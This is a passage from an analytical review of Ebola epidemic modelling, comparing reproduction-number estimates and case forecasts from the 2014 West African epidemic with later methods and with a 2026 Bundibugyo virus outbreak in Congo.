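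A likely explanation is that transmission rose and fell over several weeks at a time, as it did in Guinea in the spring of 2014. An SEIR model with a constant transmission rate can't reproduce these changes, so the fitting procedure treats them as random weekly noise. The model for Sierra Leone passed this check but did less well on a wider set of checks. Even the wider intervals from new cases are therefore only as reliable as the SEIR model.

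### Interval widths in published studies

Chretien and colleagues found the same pattern in their review, which included 16 single-country estimates of R0 that used epidemiological data and had a 95% interval. The median interval was about 85 per cent narrower for the 11 models that used cumulative counts than for the 5 that used weekly counts or other disaggregated data.

This agrees with King and colleagues' simulations, but the 11 models came from only five publications and the 5 from three, so one paper with unusually narrow intervals could strongly affect the comparison. The studies also differed in countries, dates and methods. In King and colleagues' fits for Liberia, where only the kind of data changed, the interval narrowed by about 60 per cent. Chretien and colleagues also found narrower intervals when modellers used deterministic methods, but all of those results came from a single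 study.

Modellers used running totals for practical reasons. The published counts were mostly totals, and when a health ministry had corrected a total downwards, subtracting each total from the next gave a negative number of new cases. Santermans and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the totals so that they never fell, then fitting their models to the differences.

*Temporal patterns and geographic heterogeneity of Zika virus (ZIKV) outbreaks* defends using running totals on the grounds that they smooth out reporting delays and corrections. It accepts that the resulting intervals may be too narrow, but argues that R0 can still validly be compared between places. That is reasonable for central estimates, provided the comparison doesn't depend on the stated intervals. The paper also reports a slightly better fit with running totals, but this is weak evidence for using them, because totals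 look smooth whether or not the model is right.

Intervals based on new cases are still too narrow if the modeller assumes too little noise. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examined EpiEstim, a widely used program for estimating Rt that assumes Poisson variation. If the real variance is six times the Poisson variance, the interval is too narrow by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. A nominal 90% interval then contains the true value only 50% of the time, which the paper's simulations confirmed. In its analysis of the epidemic in Guinea, the Poisson intervals for Rt rarely included 1, while intervals that allowed for extra noise often did, so in many weeks the data could not show whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking.

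Using a longer series of data can make an interval less likely to contain the true value. *A Comparative Analysis of Statistical Methods to Estimate the Reproduction Number* tested several methods on simulated epidemics. With the noisiest data, 95% intervals contained the true R0 between 51 and 98 per cent of the time after 6 weeks, depending on the method, and between 45 and 90 per cent after 15 weeks. More data narrow an interval without correcting a wrong assumption, such as constant growth in an epidemic that has begun to slow.

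### The uncertainty that chance leaves

Even with perfect case counts and the right model, R0 remains uncertain because each country has only one epidemic to observe. Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz measured this uncertainty in *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R0 of Ebola* (2016), using an SEIRD model, which adds transmission from the dead to the SEIR model. They set its parameters so that cases would double every 14.6 days on average and started each of 10,000 simulations with one infectious person.

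About 58 per cent of the simulated epidemics reached 50 cases, and Taylor and colleagues measured growth in these over the next 42 days. The middle 95 per cent of the doubling times ranged from 11.8 to 20.9 days, even though every epidemic had the same parameters and every case was counted.

They then reversed the calculation to find which values of R0 could have produced a given growth rate. For each candidate value, they simulated 10,000 epidemics and kept it if the observed growth fell within the middle 95 per cent of the simulated results. For an epidemic that doubled about every 14 days, this gave an R0 of 2.10, with an interval of 1.80 to 2.45 whose width is due to chance alone.

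They applied the method to WHO's counts up to 7 September 2014 and also let the share of infections from the dead vary between 10 and 40 per cent. Their interval for Guinea was 0.38 wide, 19 times as wide as Althaus's, and their interval for Liberia was 11 times as wide as his. They judged Althaus's intervals "evidently too narrow" and described their own as a lower bound on the uncertainty, because they had not included reporting errors. Their model also left out superspreading, and including it would have increased the effect of chance.

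Taylor and colleagues used running totals for these estimates but largely avoided the usual problem. They measured growth the same way in the simulated and real totals, and took the interval from the variation between simulations rather than from how closely a curve fitted the data. In a test on simulated epidemics, running totals and new cases gave similar ranges. The main error in many early studies was therefore treating a close fit to running totals as evidence of precision.

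### Disagreements that wider intervals do not remove

The table compares the two early sets of estimates with those from the studies that examined the intervals. King and colleagues' figures are for the stochastic model fitted to new cases.

| Country | Althaus | WHO Ebola Response Team | King and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.51 (1.50–1.52) | 1.71 (1.44–2.01) | 1.2 (1.1–1.3) | 1.24 (1.04–1.42) |
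| Liberia | 1.59 (1.57–1.60) | 1.83 (1.72–1.94) | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 2.06 (1.93–2.27) |
| Sierra Leone | 2.53 (2.41–2.67) | 2.02 (1.79–2.26) | 1.3 (1.2–1.4) | 1.71 (1.40–1.82) |

With more realistic intervals, the two early studies of Liberia would no longer appear to contradict each other. If Althaus's interval had been as wide as King and colleagues', it would have run from about 1.34 to 1.84 and included the WHO team's estimate of 1.83.

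The estimates for Sierra Leone still disagree. King and colleagues' interval ends at 1.4 and the WHO team's begins at 1.79, although neither study fitted a curve to running totals. The main reason is probably that the studies used different periods. King and colleagues fitted one transmission rate to data that included the slower growth after early July, which the WHO team excluded from its R0 estimate. The difference in periods probably also explains why the WHO team's estimate for Guinea is higher than the two later ones.

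The method of measuring growth may also have affected the estimates for Sierra Leone. Taylor and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the running total of cases, which rose almost twentyfold, from 79 on 1 June to more than 1,500 in early September. In King and colleagues' data, weekly new cases only tripled between the second half of June and early September. Fitting an exponential curve to the total can overstate growth when new cases are not growing exponentially. This probably explains part of the gap between the estimates of 1.71 and 1.3.

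Using running totals of cases explains little of the difference between central estimates. In King and colleagues' fits, replacing new cases with running totals changed the estimate of R0 by no more than 0.1. The gap between Althaus's estimates and the WHO team's was 0.20 for Guinea, 0.24 for Liberia and 0.51 for Sierra Leone. Most of it must come from the assumed time between infections, the period covered and the structure of the model.

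### Uncertainty about the model

No study's interval accounts for uncertainty in the quantities that the modeller fixed in advance. Althaus, for example, fixed the durations in the model, and the resulting interval for Liberia is far from 1.91, the R0 that the same growth rate gives with the WHO team's serial interval. A stochastic model fitted to new cases would also leave out this uncertainty if the modeller fixed the same durations.

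Combining several studies can capture some of this uncertainty. Park and colleagues pooled the growth rates and generation intervals from seven early studies of COVID-19 and obtained an R0 of 3.0 (2.1 to 4.6). Their interval was wider than those of six of the seven studies. One group revised its published estimate within days from 3.8 (3.6 to 4.0) to 3.11 (2.39 to 4.13), making the interval more than four times as wide. Park and colleagues warned that even their pooled interval was probably too narrow, because the studies used overlapping data.

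A planner in Liberia in late September 2014 would have learned more from comparing studies than from a single interval. Althaus's interval implied that responders had to prevent 36 to 38 per cent of transmission, whereas the three national estimates then available (1.59, 1.72 and 1.83) implied 37, 42 and 45 per cent.

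## From reproduction numbers to case forecasts

R0 estimates of 1.59 and 1.83 for Liberia led to fairly similar advice on control, because they implied that control measures had to prevent 37 and 45 per cent of transmission respectively. Forecasts are much more sensitive to such differences, because a small change in how many people each case infects compounds with every generation, and some teams projected ten or more generations ahead.

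### How small differences compound

If each case infects R other people, the number of new cases changes by a factor of R to the power of n over n generations. In Wong and colleagues' review, the median R0 was 1.30 for Guinea and 1.84 for Liberia, which is 42 per cent higher. The table compares how the number of new cases would grow under these two values if each generation lasts 15 days.

| Time | Growth in new cases, R0 of 1.30 | Growth in new cases, R0 of 1.84 | Ratio |
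|---|---|---|---|
| 3 generations (45 days) | 2.2 times | 6.2 times | 2.8 |
| 6 generations (90 days) | 4.8 times | 39 times | 8 |
| 10 generations (150 days) | 14 times | 445 times | 32 |

The uncertainty within a single study compounds in the same way. The WHO Ebola Response Team's 95% interval for Guinea was 1.44 to 2.01. Over ten generations, new cases would grow 38-fold at the lower end and about 1,080-fold at the upper end.

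Some disagreements about R0 make no difference to a forecast, because future case numbers depend on the growth rate. The SEIR models that gave R0 values of 1.66 and 2.09 for Liberia assumed different durations for the stages of infection but had the same growth rate, so their forecasts would be the same.

### The WHO team's projection for November 2014

On 23 September 2014, the WHO team projected in *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* that the three countries would have more than 20,000 confirmed and probable cases by 2 November. It based the projection on the average Rt from 28 July to 7 September rather than R0, and assumed control measures would not change. The calculation accounted for random variation in transmission and uncertainty in Rt.

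Basing the forecast on recent transmission made a large difference for Sierra Leone. Cases there had doubled every 12.8 days early on, but the team's latest estimate of the doubling time was 30.2 days. Over the seven weeks from 14 September to 2 November, weekly new cases would have grown 14-fold at the early rate and threefold at the recent one.

The next table compares the projection with the counts for 11 November in the CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014).

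| Country | Projected for 2 November | Reported by 11 November | Projected divided by reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 5,740 | 1,919 | 3.0 |
| Liberia | 9,890 | 6,878 | 1.4 |
| Sierra Leone | 5,000 | 5,586 | 0.9 |
| Total | 20,630 | 14,383 | 1.4 |

The comparison makes the projection look slightly more accurate than it was, because the reported counts include suspected cases and nine extra days. The largest error was for Guinea, where Rt had fluctuated around 1 until July and then risen to 1.81. At the doubling time the team estimated for this surge, weekly cases would have grown almost ninefold in seven weeks, but they peaked at 292 in the week of 5 to 11 October.

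*Ebola cases to explode without drastic action* (Larson and Dosso, 2014) quotes Christopher Dye, WHO's head of strategy and a co-author of the forecast, as saying that the team had "rather modestly" stopped at 2 November. Dye added that continuing to 2 January would give "hundreds of thousands" of cases. If each country's total had kept doubling at the team's latest rate, the three countries would have had about 165,000 cases in total by 2 January.

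### The CDC's projection for January 2015

The best-known forecast came out on the same day. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) projected that, without additional interventions or changes in people's behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for under-reporting.

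The EbolaResponse spreadsheet model divided patients into three groups. A patient at home without effective isolation infected 0.3 people a day for six days, or 1.8 in total. The total was 0.12 for a patient in hospital and 0.18 for a patient at home with precautions, including a safe burial if needed. In late August, the Liberian version had 10 per cent of patients in hospital, 8 per cent at home with precautions and 82 per cent at home without effective isolation, which gives an average of 1.5 infections per case.

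The WHO team's recent Rt for Liberia was almost identical, at 1.51. But the CDC model used a mean incubation period of 6.3 days, so its generation interval was about 10 days, compared with the WHO team's 15.3. Cases in Liberia therefore doubled every 15 to 20 days in the CDC model and every 23.6 days in the WHO team's estimate. Over the 145 days from 28 August to 20 January, doubling every 17.5 days multiplies new cases by about 310, compared with about 70 for doubling every 23.6 days.

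Meltzer and colleagues fitted the model by hand, adjusting the daily risks, the share of patients in each group and the number of imported cases until the modelled totals looked close to the reported ones. The final model gave 1,552 cases for Liberia, against 1,550 reported. With so many adjustable values, such a close match is weak evidence that the model can predict new data. The next two weeks of reports, which they had not used in the fit, were a better test. The model was 9 per cent too high for Liberia after 11 days and 7 per cent too low for Sierra Leone after 16 days.

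They also projected about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by 30 September. The CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (2014) gives 5,479 cases for 23 September, and its October update gives 8,371 for 19 October. Linear interpolation between these counts gives about 6,300 cases on 30 September, so the projection was more than a quarter too high after a month. Missing reports may explain part of that gap, because WHO added 3,792 older cases to its regional total in late October.

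The uncorrected projection of 550,000 cases by 20 January covered only two of the three countries, yet it was about 19 times the 28,616 cases that all three had in the entire epidemic. The projection was also very sensitive to the growth rate. To reach that total from 8,000 on 30 September, cases would have to double every 18.4 days. If they doubled every 20 days, the approximate rate Meltzer and colleagues gave, the total would be about 390,000.

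Meltzer and colleagues based their correction for under-reporting on bed use in Liberia on a single day, 28 August. Their uncorrected model had Ebola patients occupying 143 beds, while experts put the number at 320. From this comparison the team derived a factor of 2.5, which they applied to both Liberia and Sierra Leone. Dividing 320 by 143 gives only 2.2, and their corrected model had 367 beds in use, more than the experts' figure. They acknowledged that treatment units might have turned patients away and that under-reporting could vary by region and over time. In January 2015 the CDC lowered the factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2015).

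### A projection for the end of 2014

Fisman and colleagues projected more than 25,000 infections by the end of 2014. They used data up to 22 August and their two-parameter formula, in which growth slows a little with each generation. The count was 17,908 on 7 December, according to the CDC's December update, and about 21,000 on 11 January, according to the blog emptywheel (2015). The projection was therefore about 25 per cent too high after four months, a much smaller error than that of the CDC's projection.

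The slowing improved the forecast. If cases had kept growing at the formula's August rate, its end-of-year total would have been about 40 per cent higher. But the formula was wrong about the direction of the epidemic. It predicted at least 5,000 new cases per 15 days in late December, and rising, while the two reported counts imply about 1,300. Fisman and colleagues expected a peak in April 2015 and a final size above 140,000, five times the actual total.

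They warned that the long-range result depended heavily on the control parameter, d. Raising d from 0.009 to 0.014 in September 2014 reduced the final size from more than 140,000 to fewer than 10,000. Yet values of d between 0.01 and 0.015 all fitted the data well when combined with a suitable R0, so the August counts could not determine d precisely enough to predict the epidemic's final size.

### Forecasts compared with later counts

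Chretien and colleagues compared 22 status quo forecasts, which assumed no response beyond the measures already in place, with the totals that WHO later reported, and found that 18 were too high. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low and their errors were independent, 18 or more would be too high only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Forecasts based on the same case counts do not have independent errors, but such a lopsided result still suggests a shared cause.

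They then analysed what affected the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction:

- The error rose by 29 per cent for each additional week of forecast horizon. If this increase compounds, the error grows about tenfold over nine weeks.
- It fell by 14 per cent for each week later in the epidemic that a team made its forecast.
- It was 90 per cent lower in models that restrained growth, for example with a decay term or with contacts that varied by place.

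The country and the number of model parameters made no significant difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 22 forecasts. The review could also include only published work.

Wong and colleagues found that the median ratio of forecast to reported cases was 4.35 (middle half 1.52 to 15.03) for models that allowed for under-reporting and 1.19 (0.98 to 1.53) for models that did not. Correcting for under-reporting seems to have made forecasts much worse.

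However, the review divided both kinds of forecast by WHO's reported cases. A corrected forecast estimates all cases, including unreported ones, so with the CDC's correction factor of 2.5, even a perfect forecast would be 2.5 times the reported count. Dividing 4.35 by 2.5 gives 1.74, much closer to 1.19. This adjustment is rough because the models used different corrections, but it shows that the comparison exaggerates the difference.

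The mismatch doesn't explain the worst forecasts. A quarter of the corrected forecasts were at least 15 times the reported count, and dividing them by 2.5 still leaves them at least six times the reported count. Most uncorrected forecasts were also too high, which agrees with Chretien and colleagues' result.

### Wrong estimates or changing transmission

A forecast can fail because the modeller misjudged transmission at the start or because transmission changed afterwards. The evidence suggests that most of the large errors in 2014 occurred because transmission changed.

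The CDC's projection is the clearest case, because its estimate of 1.5 infections per case in Liberia was not unusually high and its forecasts for the first two weeks were accurate. A different constant growth rate would not have fit the reported cases either, because growth slowed over time. Reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone rose from 2,667 in late August to 15,616 on 7 December. Steady growth of 19 per cent every ten days would produce that rise, but it would give only 4,200 cases on 23 September, when the countries had reported 5,479.

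Shaman and colleagues tracked how such errors developed by making a new six-week forecast every week from August 2014 and comparing earlier ones with incoming WHO totals. The table shows the errors in their forecasts from 17 August, which assumed that the effectiveness of interventions would not change.

| Weeks ahead | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | +2% | +5% |
| 2 | −25% | +8% | +2% |
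| 3 | −30% | +22% | +6% |
| 4 | −28% | +37% | +9% |
| 5 | −18% | +63% | +18% |
| 6 | +1% | +109% | +28% |

These are errors in running totals, which include cases already known when the forecast began, so the errors in new cases were mostly larger. For Liberia, the error nearly tripled between the fourth and sixth weeks, although the forecast's assumptions did not change. The small error for Guinea in week six was luck, since a forecast made two weeks later was 281 per cent too high after only four weeks.

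Shaman and colleagues also ran a scenario with improved control, but its forecast for Liberia was still 27 per cent too high after six weeks. They suspected that the main cause was biased data, especially late reports, and that better control played a smaller part. The older cases that WHO added in October partly support this explanation, because the early forecasts would have exceeded a complete count by less.

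Transmission can also slow without any organised response, as it did early on in Guéckédou. A model with constant transmission and uniform mixing would have overestimated cases there even if the response had stayed the same, as the model assumed. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* recommends treating any early forecast beyond a few weeks as a scenario.

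Some modellers at the time allowed for changing conditions. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* describes a model in which the rates of hospital admission, health worker infection and safe burial varied over time, and explicitly contrasts it with the WHO and CDC models.

Errors in estimating R0 still affected forecasts, particularly their stated uncertainty. When King and colleagues forecast Sierra Leone's epidemic using a deterministic model fitted to cumulative case counts, the uncertainty range started too narrow and widened too slowly, because the model left out the random events that make epidemics diverge. A planner relying on that range would not have known how quickly the forecast was becoming less reliable.

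### Weekly forecasts for Western Area

The most thorough test of real-time forecasting covers Western Area, the part of Sierra Leone that includes Freetown. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) evaluated the model they had used during the epidemic to make weekly forecasts and help plan hospital beds. The evaluation starts from 24 August 2014, though they began publishing the forecasts only in late November.

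The modellers used an SEIR model in which the transmission rate could drift from day to day, and refitted it each week to the latest cases. The estimated reproduction number fell from 2.9 in mid-August to 1.3 in early November, 0.9 in early December and 0.3 in early February. The mid-August estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 6.9.

Funk and colleagues mainly assessed calibration, or whether events occur as often as the forecasts imply. For example, about half of the later counts should fall within a well-calibrated model's 50% ranges. They compared 16 ways of running the fitted model forward. The best one kept transmission at its latest estimated value and left out chance effects. Its forecasts showed no evidence of poor calibration one or two weeks ahead, some evidence at three weeks, and strong evidence at four.

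They also compared it with three simpler methods. The table gives the average difference between the central forecast and the weekly number of cases reported later.

| Method | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR model with changing transmission | 42 | 65 | 93 |
| Statistical time series without a transmission model | 43 | 60 | 73 |
| Assumption that weekly cases stay the same | 47 | 61 | 71 |
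| SEIR model with one constant transmission rate | 130 | 160 | 210 |

The two SEIR models had nearly the same structure and used the same case data, but the one with constant transmission had about three times the error after one week. This is strong evidence that assuming constant transmission was a major cause of poor forecasts. The results also limit the case for complex models. At two and three weeks, assuming that weekly cases would stay the same gave a slightly better central forecast than the best SEIR version, although its uncertainty ranges were poorly calibrated.

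Even the best SEIR version overestimated cases, and more so the further ahead it forecast. About 56 per cent of its forecast probability lay above the number later reported at one week ahead, and about 72 per cent at five weeks. Funk and colleagues attributed this partly to the model's lack of a downward trend in transmission. Its estimates could reflect a fall that had already happened, but its forecasts did not assume that transmission would keep falling.

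During the epidemic, the modellers published forecasts no more than three weeks ahead, but the version they used was poorly calibrated at every horizon. They concluded that checking the forecasts as new data arrived would have led them to choose a better version early on. The evaluation used at most 24 forecasts per horizon, all from one area, so it does not establish two weeks as a general limit for Ebola forecasts. However, two weeks is about one generation of infections, and most people who will fall ill in that time are already infected.

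### Projections as warnings

Defenders of the status quo projections argue that they were meant to show what would happen without action, so the warning has worked if governments act and the projected cases never occur. The CDC presented its projection this way from the start. Its director, Tom Frieden, told reporters that a surge in effort could "break the back of the epidemic", according to Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic*. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as countries carried out their promised measures.

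The projection may well have encouraged a larger response. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (2016), Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues at the CDC say that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid because of the projection "and other factors", including a United Nations assessment. By March 2015, ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. The CDC team also cites an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October. If those cases had occurred and doubled every 20 days, they would have reached about 150,000 by 20 January. The response could therefore account for a substantial part of the gap, if growth would otherwise have stayed exponential.

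The timing in Liberia is harder to reconcile with this defence. Reported cases there peaked at 509 in the week of 14 to 20 September, before the CDC published its projection. Incubation took an average of 11.4 days and notification a further 6, so most of those patients had caught the virus around the end of August. Transmission had therefore probably begun to fall before the projection could influence anyone. Liberia's counts were unreliable that autumn, so the true peak may have been somewhat later.

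The CDC's intervention scenarios allow a more direct test, because they include a response. In one of them, the share of Liberian patients in treatment units starts to rise on 23 September and reaches 70 per cent in late December. New cases still peak at 1,335 a day, or about 9,300 a week, 18 times the highest weekly count Liberia reported. Under-reporting by a factor of 2.5 would explain only a small part of that difference. In the model, each 30-day delay in starting this increase roughly tripled the peak, which was the CDC's main argument for urgency.

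Another scenario was much closer to what happened. It assumed that isolation began to improve on 24 August, mostly through precautions at home and safe burials. In this scenario, 25 per cent of patients were in treatment units and 30 per cent were at home with precautions by late September. With the model's infection risks, each case would then infect about 0.9 others, so the epidemic would start to shrink at about the time it actually did. This suggests that the model represented the effect of isolation reasonably well, but that the status quo Meltzer and colleagues projected was already ending in Liberia.

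The defence fits Sierra Leone better. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* reports that cases exceeded the available beds from August to November, and that incidence declined in many areas in December, when more beds opened. In Western Area, the estimated reproduction number fell below 1 between early November and early December. But most of its decline, from 2.9 to 1.3, came before the December beds opened, and Funk and colleagues thought growing public awareness had probably contributed. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* also found that the reproduction number declined in Sierra Leone, but only from about 2.5 to 1.9 by December. A value of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with the CDC's counts, in which weekly cases peaked in mid-November.

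A warning also didn't need to extend to January. The WHO team's shorter projection conveyed the same urgency and was about 40 per cent too high. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be more appropriate. That limit would have ended their own projection in late November, at roughly 60,000 to 75,000 reported cases. This would still have been at least four times the actual count, but it would have excluded the later weeks, when compounding turned an error of that size into one of more than half a million cases.

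## Changes in practice and the test of the 2026 outbreak

After the West African epidemic, reviewers proposed remedies for these problems. King and colleagues advised modellers to fit stochastic models to new cases. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* called for faster release of case data, detailed records of some transmission chains, shared online platforms, and forecasts that combine several models. Chretien and colleagues suggested running the competing models in a common testing environment to find out why their R0 estimates differed. Evidence on these remedies comes from simulated epidemics, COVID-19 and, since May 2026, a large new Ebola outbreak.

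### Shared parameters and records

Nash and colleagues released the data from their review, including 1,280 parameter values, in a free software package called epireview. Modellers can now quickly see how much published values differ. Rerunning the models is harder, because only 37 of the 522 papers in the review mentioned publicly available code.

Of the 1,229 values in the database that Nash and colleagues could link to a species of the virus, 92 per cent were for Zaire virus. They found no serial interval for Bundibugyo virus, the species behind the 2026 outbreak, and no R0 estimate for it that met their quality threshold. Van Kerkhove and colleagues had found no R0 estimate for this virus in 2015 either.

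Access to case data has improved. In the 2026 outbreak, Congo's national biomedical research institute, INRB, has led a project that openly shares data and analysis scripts, according to Feedbagel's *Epidemiological data and scripts for the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak (BDBV)*. Imperial College London says it is developing a workflow with Congolese partners to turn raw patient records into finished reports. But the official situation reports contain only totals, and later reports revise earlier ones, according to ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026).

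### The Ebola forecasting challenge

Researchers set up a forecasting challenge in June 2015. Funk and colleagues explain that they used simulated outbreaks because the epidemic had ended in most places by then. The organisers generated these outbreaks with a detailed model of individual people in Liberia. Ajelli and Merler describe in *The RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge* how they also created a database of simulated patients and imitated the way data were collected and reported in 2014.

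*The RAPIDD Ebola Forecasting Challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the challenge, in which 16 academic teams and US government agencies used eight independent modelling approaches. They had to predict 140 quantities, including weekly cases up to four weeks ahead, at five points in each of four outbreaks. In three of the outbreaks, interventions brought transmission under control. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* describes the fourth as uncontrolled, with a temporary fall in cases.

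A weighted average of the eight models predicted weekly cases better than any single model. More complex models were no more accurate than simpler ones, and the best short-term forecasts came from models with few parameters fitted to a short, recent part of the outbreak. This agrees with Funk and colleagues' findings in Western Area. All the teams predicted the fourth outbreak poorly. That outbreak was uncontrolled and had unreliable data, the conditions in which responders most need a forecast.

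The forecasting challenge is good evidence for combining short-term forecasts, but averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. Most of the 2014 forecasts were too high, so their average would have been too high as well.

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* compared expert and model forecasts for the Congolese epidemic of 2018 to 2020 and found that they predicted the virus's spread between areas about equally well.

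### Swapping assumptions between methods

The closest example of the comparison Chretien and colleagues wanted comes from COVID-19 in Germany, where several teams regularly published estimates of Rt. On 27 October 2020, Bavaria's governor, Markus Söder, cited an Rt of 0.57 for the state, and opposition politicians demanded looser restrictions. Germany's public health agency put it at 0.9 the same day. An Rt of 0.57 means each generation of infections is 43 per cent smaller than the last, compared with 10 per cent smaller at 0.9.

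Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?*, reproduced the national estimates of eight teams for April 2020 to June 2021. On average, two teams' estimates differed by 0.15, a substantial gap because most estimates lay between 0.75 and 1.25. The researchers then gave all the methods the same settings, one step at a time:

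1. They used the same source of case data.
2. They set the period over which each estimate averages the data to seven days, where the method allowed it.
3. They set the mean generation interval to 4 days. The teams' own values had ranged from 3.6 to 10.3 days.
4. They shifted the estimates in time to allow for different assumptions about incubation and reporting delays.

After the four steps, the range of average differences between pairs of teams fell from 0.03–0.32 to 0.01–0.07. The remaining differences came from the statistical methods and how each team prepared its data.

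In a second experiment, Brockhaus and colleagues started from one standard method and changed a single choice at a time. Changing the averaging period or the generation interval affected the estimates more than changing the statistical method did. The intervals around the estimates remained very different even after the settings matched, partly because the standard method made a Poisson assumption. Allowing for extra variation in that method made its intervals considerably wider.

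These results support the view that assumptions about the generation interval, the time between infections, caused much of the disagreement over Ebola. They don't show how much, because Germany had far more cases than West Africa and its Rt stayed close to 1, where the generation interval affects estimates least. The statistical method may matter more when there are few cases. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* cites a simulation study in which methods disagreed most early in an outbreak, when data were sparse.

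That paper suggests that such disagreements strengthen the case for using several methods together. Brockhaus and colleagues are more cautious about averaging reproduction numbers, because the estimates usually rely on the same data and an average of results based on different generation intervals doesn't reflect a clear assumption about the generation interval. They prefer Park and colleagues' approach of pooling the growth rate and the generation interval separately.

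Scoring forecasts doesn't solve this problem either. Brockhaus and colleagues note that errors in Rt and the generation interval can cancel each other out, so a model with a poor estimate of Rt can still forecast cases well.

### The Bundibugyo outbreak

WHO received an alert about a deadly illness in Ituri, a province in north-eastern Congo, on 5 May 2026, according to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reports that INRB found an Ebola virus other than Zaire virus in 8 of 13 samples on 14 May. Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks the next day, and WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May.

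The earliest documented symptoms began on 24 April, but the virus had probably been spreading since well before then. The CDC estimated in June that the first person caught it from an animal in mid to late February. If so, it spread unrecognised for about three months, as Zaire virus had in Guinea in 2013 and 2014.

Uganda declared its outbreak over on 28 July after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, according to Langtree's *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (2026). The outbreak continues in Congo, which had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African epidemic was larger. France has diagnosed a case in a returning aid worker, and ECDC's *Importation of Ebola cases to Kenya and Nigeria* (2026) reports cases in two more African countries in October.

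The table shows confirmed cases in Congo. The last three rows come from WHO, and the earlier ones from the CDC, Scientific American's *Just how big is the new Ebola outbreak?*, *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, Langtree, and *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*.

| Date, 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths | New cases per day since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
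| 2 June | 363 | 62 | – |
| 13 June | 782 | 181 | 38 |
| 24 June | 1,000 | 254 | 20 |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 | 72 |
| 15 August | 4,945 | 2,325 | 84 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 77 |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 80 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 67 |

Since late July, the number of new confirmed cases has stayed at roughly 70 to 80 a day. If health workers found a steady share of cases, Rt was close to 1 for four months. Limited testing could also produce such a plateau, as it could have in Liberia in 2014, when the laboratory was overloaded. Meanwhile, the number of affected health zones rose from 33 in late June to 69 in early December.

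A simple forecast that assumed a constant number of new cases each week would have worked well here. Congo confirmed 567 cases in one week in late July. Projecting that rate forward from 30 July would have given about 13,700 cases by 2 December, 9 per cent too many.

### Estimating the number of undetected cases

The first modelling studies tried to estimate how many people had caught the virus. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, started from the 240 suspected and confirmed deaths that Congo had reported by 27 May. In their main calculation, they assumed that 30 per cent of these deaths, or 72, were from Ebola. If 33 per cent of patients die, 72 deaths correspond to about 218 cases.

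Among patients who die, death comes an average of 11.4 days after the first symptoms, so the deaths reflect an earlier, smaller outbreak. If cases double every 10 days, the total roughly doubles during that delay, which gives an estimate of 451 cases.

The 95% interval of 396 to 511 covers only random variation in the number of deaths. When McCabe and colleagues also varied the doubling time, the fatality rate and the share of deaths due to Ebola, the estimate ranged from 306 to 2,521. The main estimate was probably too low, because Congo had confirmed 452 cases by 4 June, and many of those patients must have been ill by late May.

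Other estimates used cases found in travellers abroad. If researchers know how many people cross a border each day, and assume that infected people travel as often as everyone else, they can use the number of cases found abroad to estimate the number in the country of origin. McCabe and colleagues applied this method to three cases in Uganda. Epistorm, a modelling group led by Northeastern University, used two cases in Kampala. In *Estimating true size of the Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), the company BlueDot used 14 imported cases. Epiforecasts, a group that includes modellers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, combined case and death counts from Congo with exported cases.

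| Source | Date, 2026 | Evidence | Estimated size | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistorm | mid-May | travellers | 773 | 237–1,811 (90%) |
| McCabe and colleagues | 27 May | deaths | 451 | 396–511 (95%) |
| McCabe and colleagues | 27 May | travellers | 945 | 196–2,274 (95%) |
| BlueDot | 9 June | travellers | 1,345 | 735–2,255 (95%) |
| BlueDot, allowing for border closure | 9 June | travellers | 2,689 | 1,471–4,512 (95%) |
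| Epiforecasts | 13 June | several sources | – | 2,321–8,011 (90%) |

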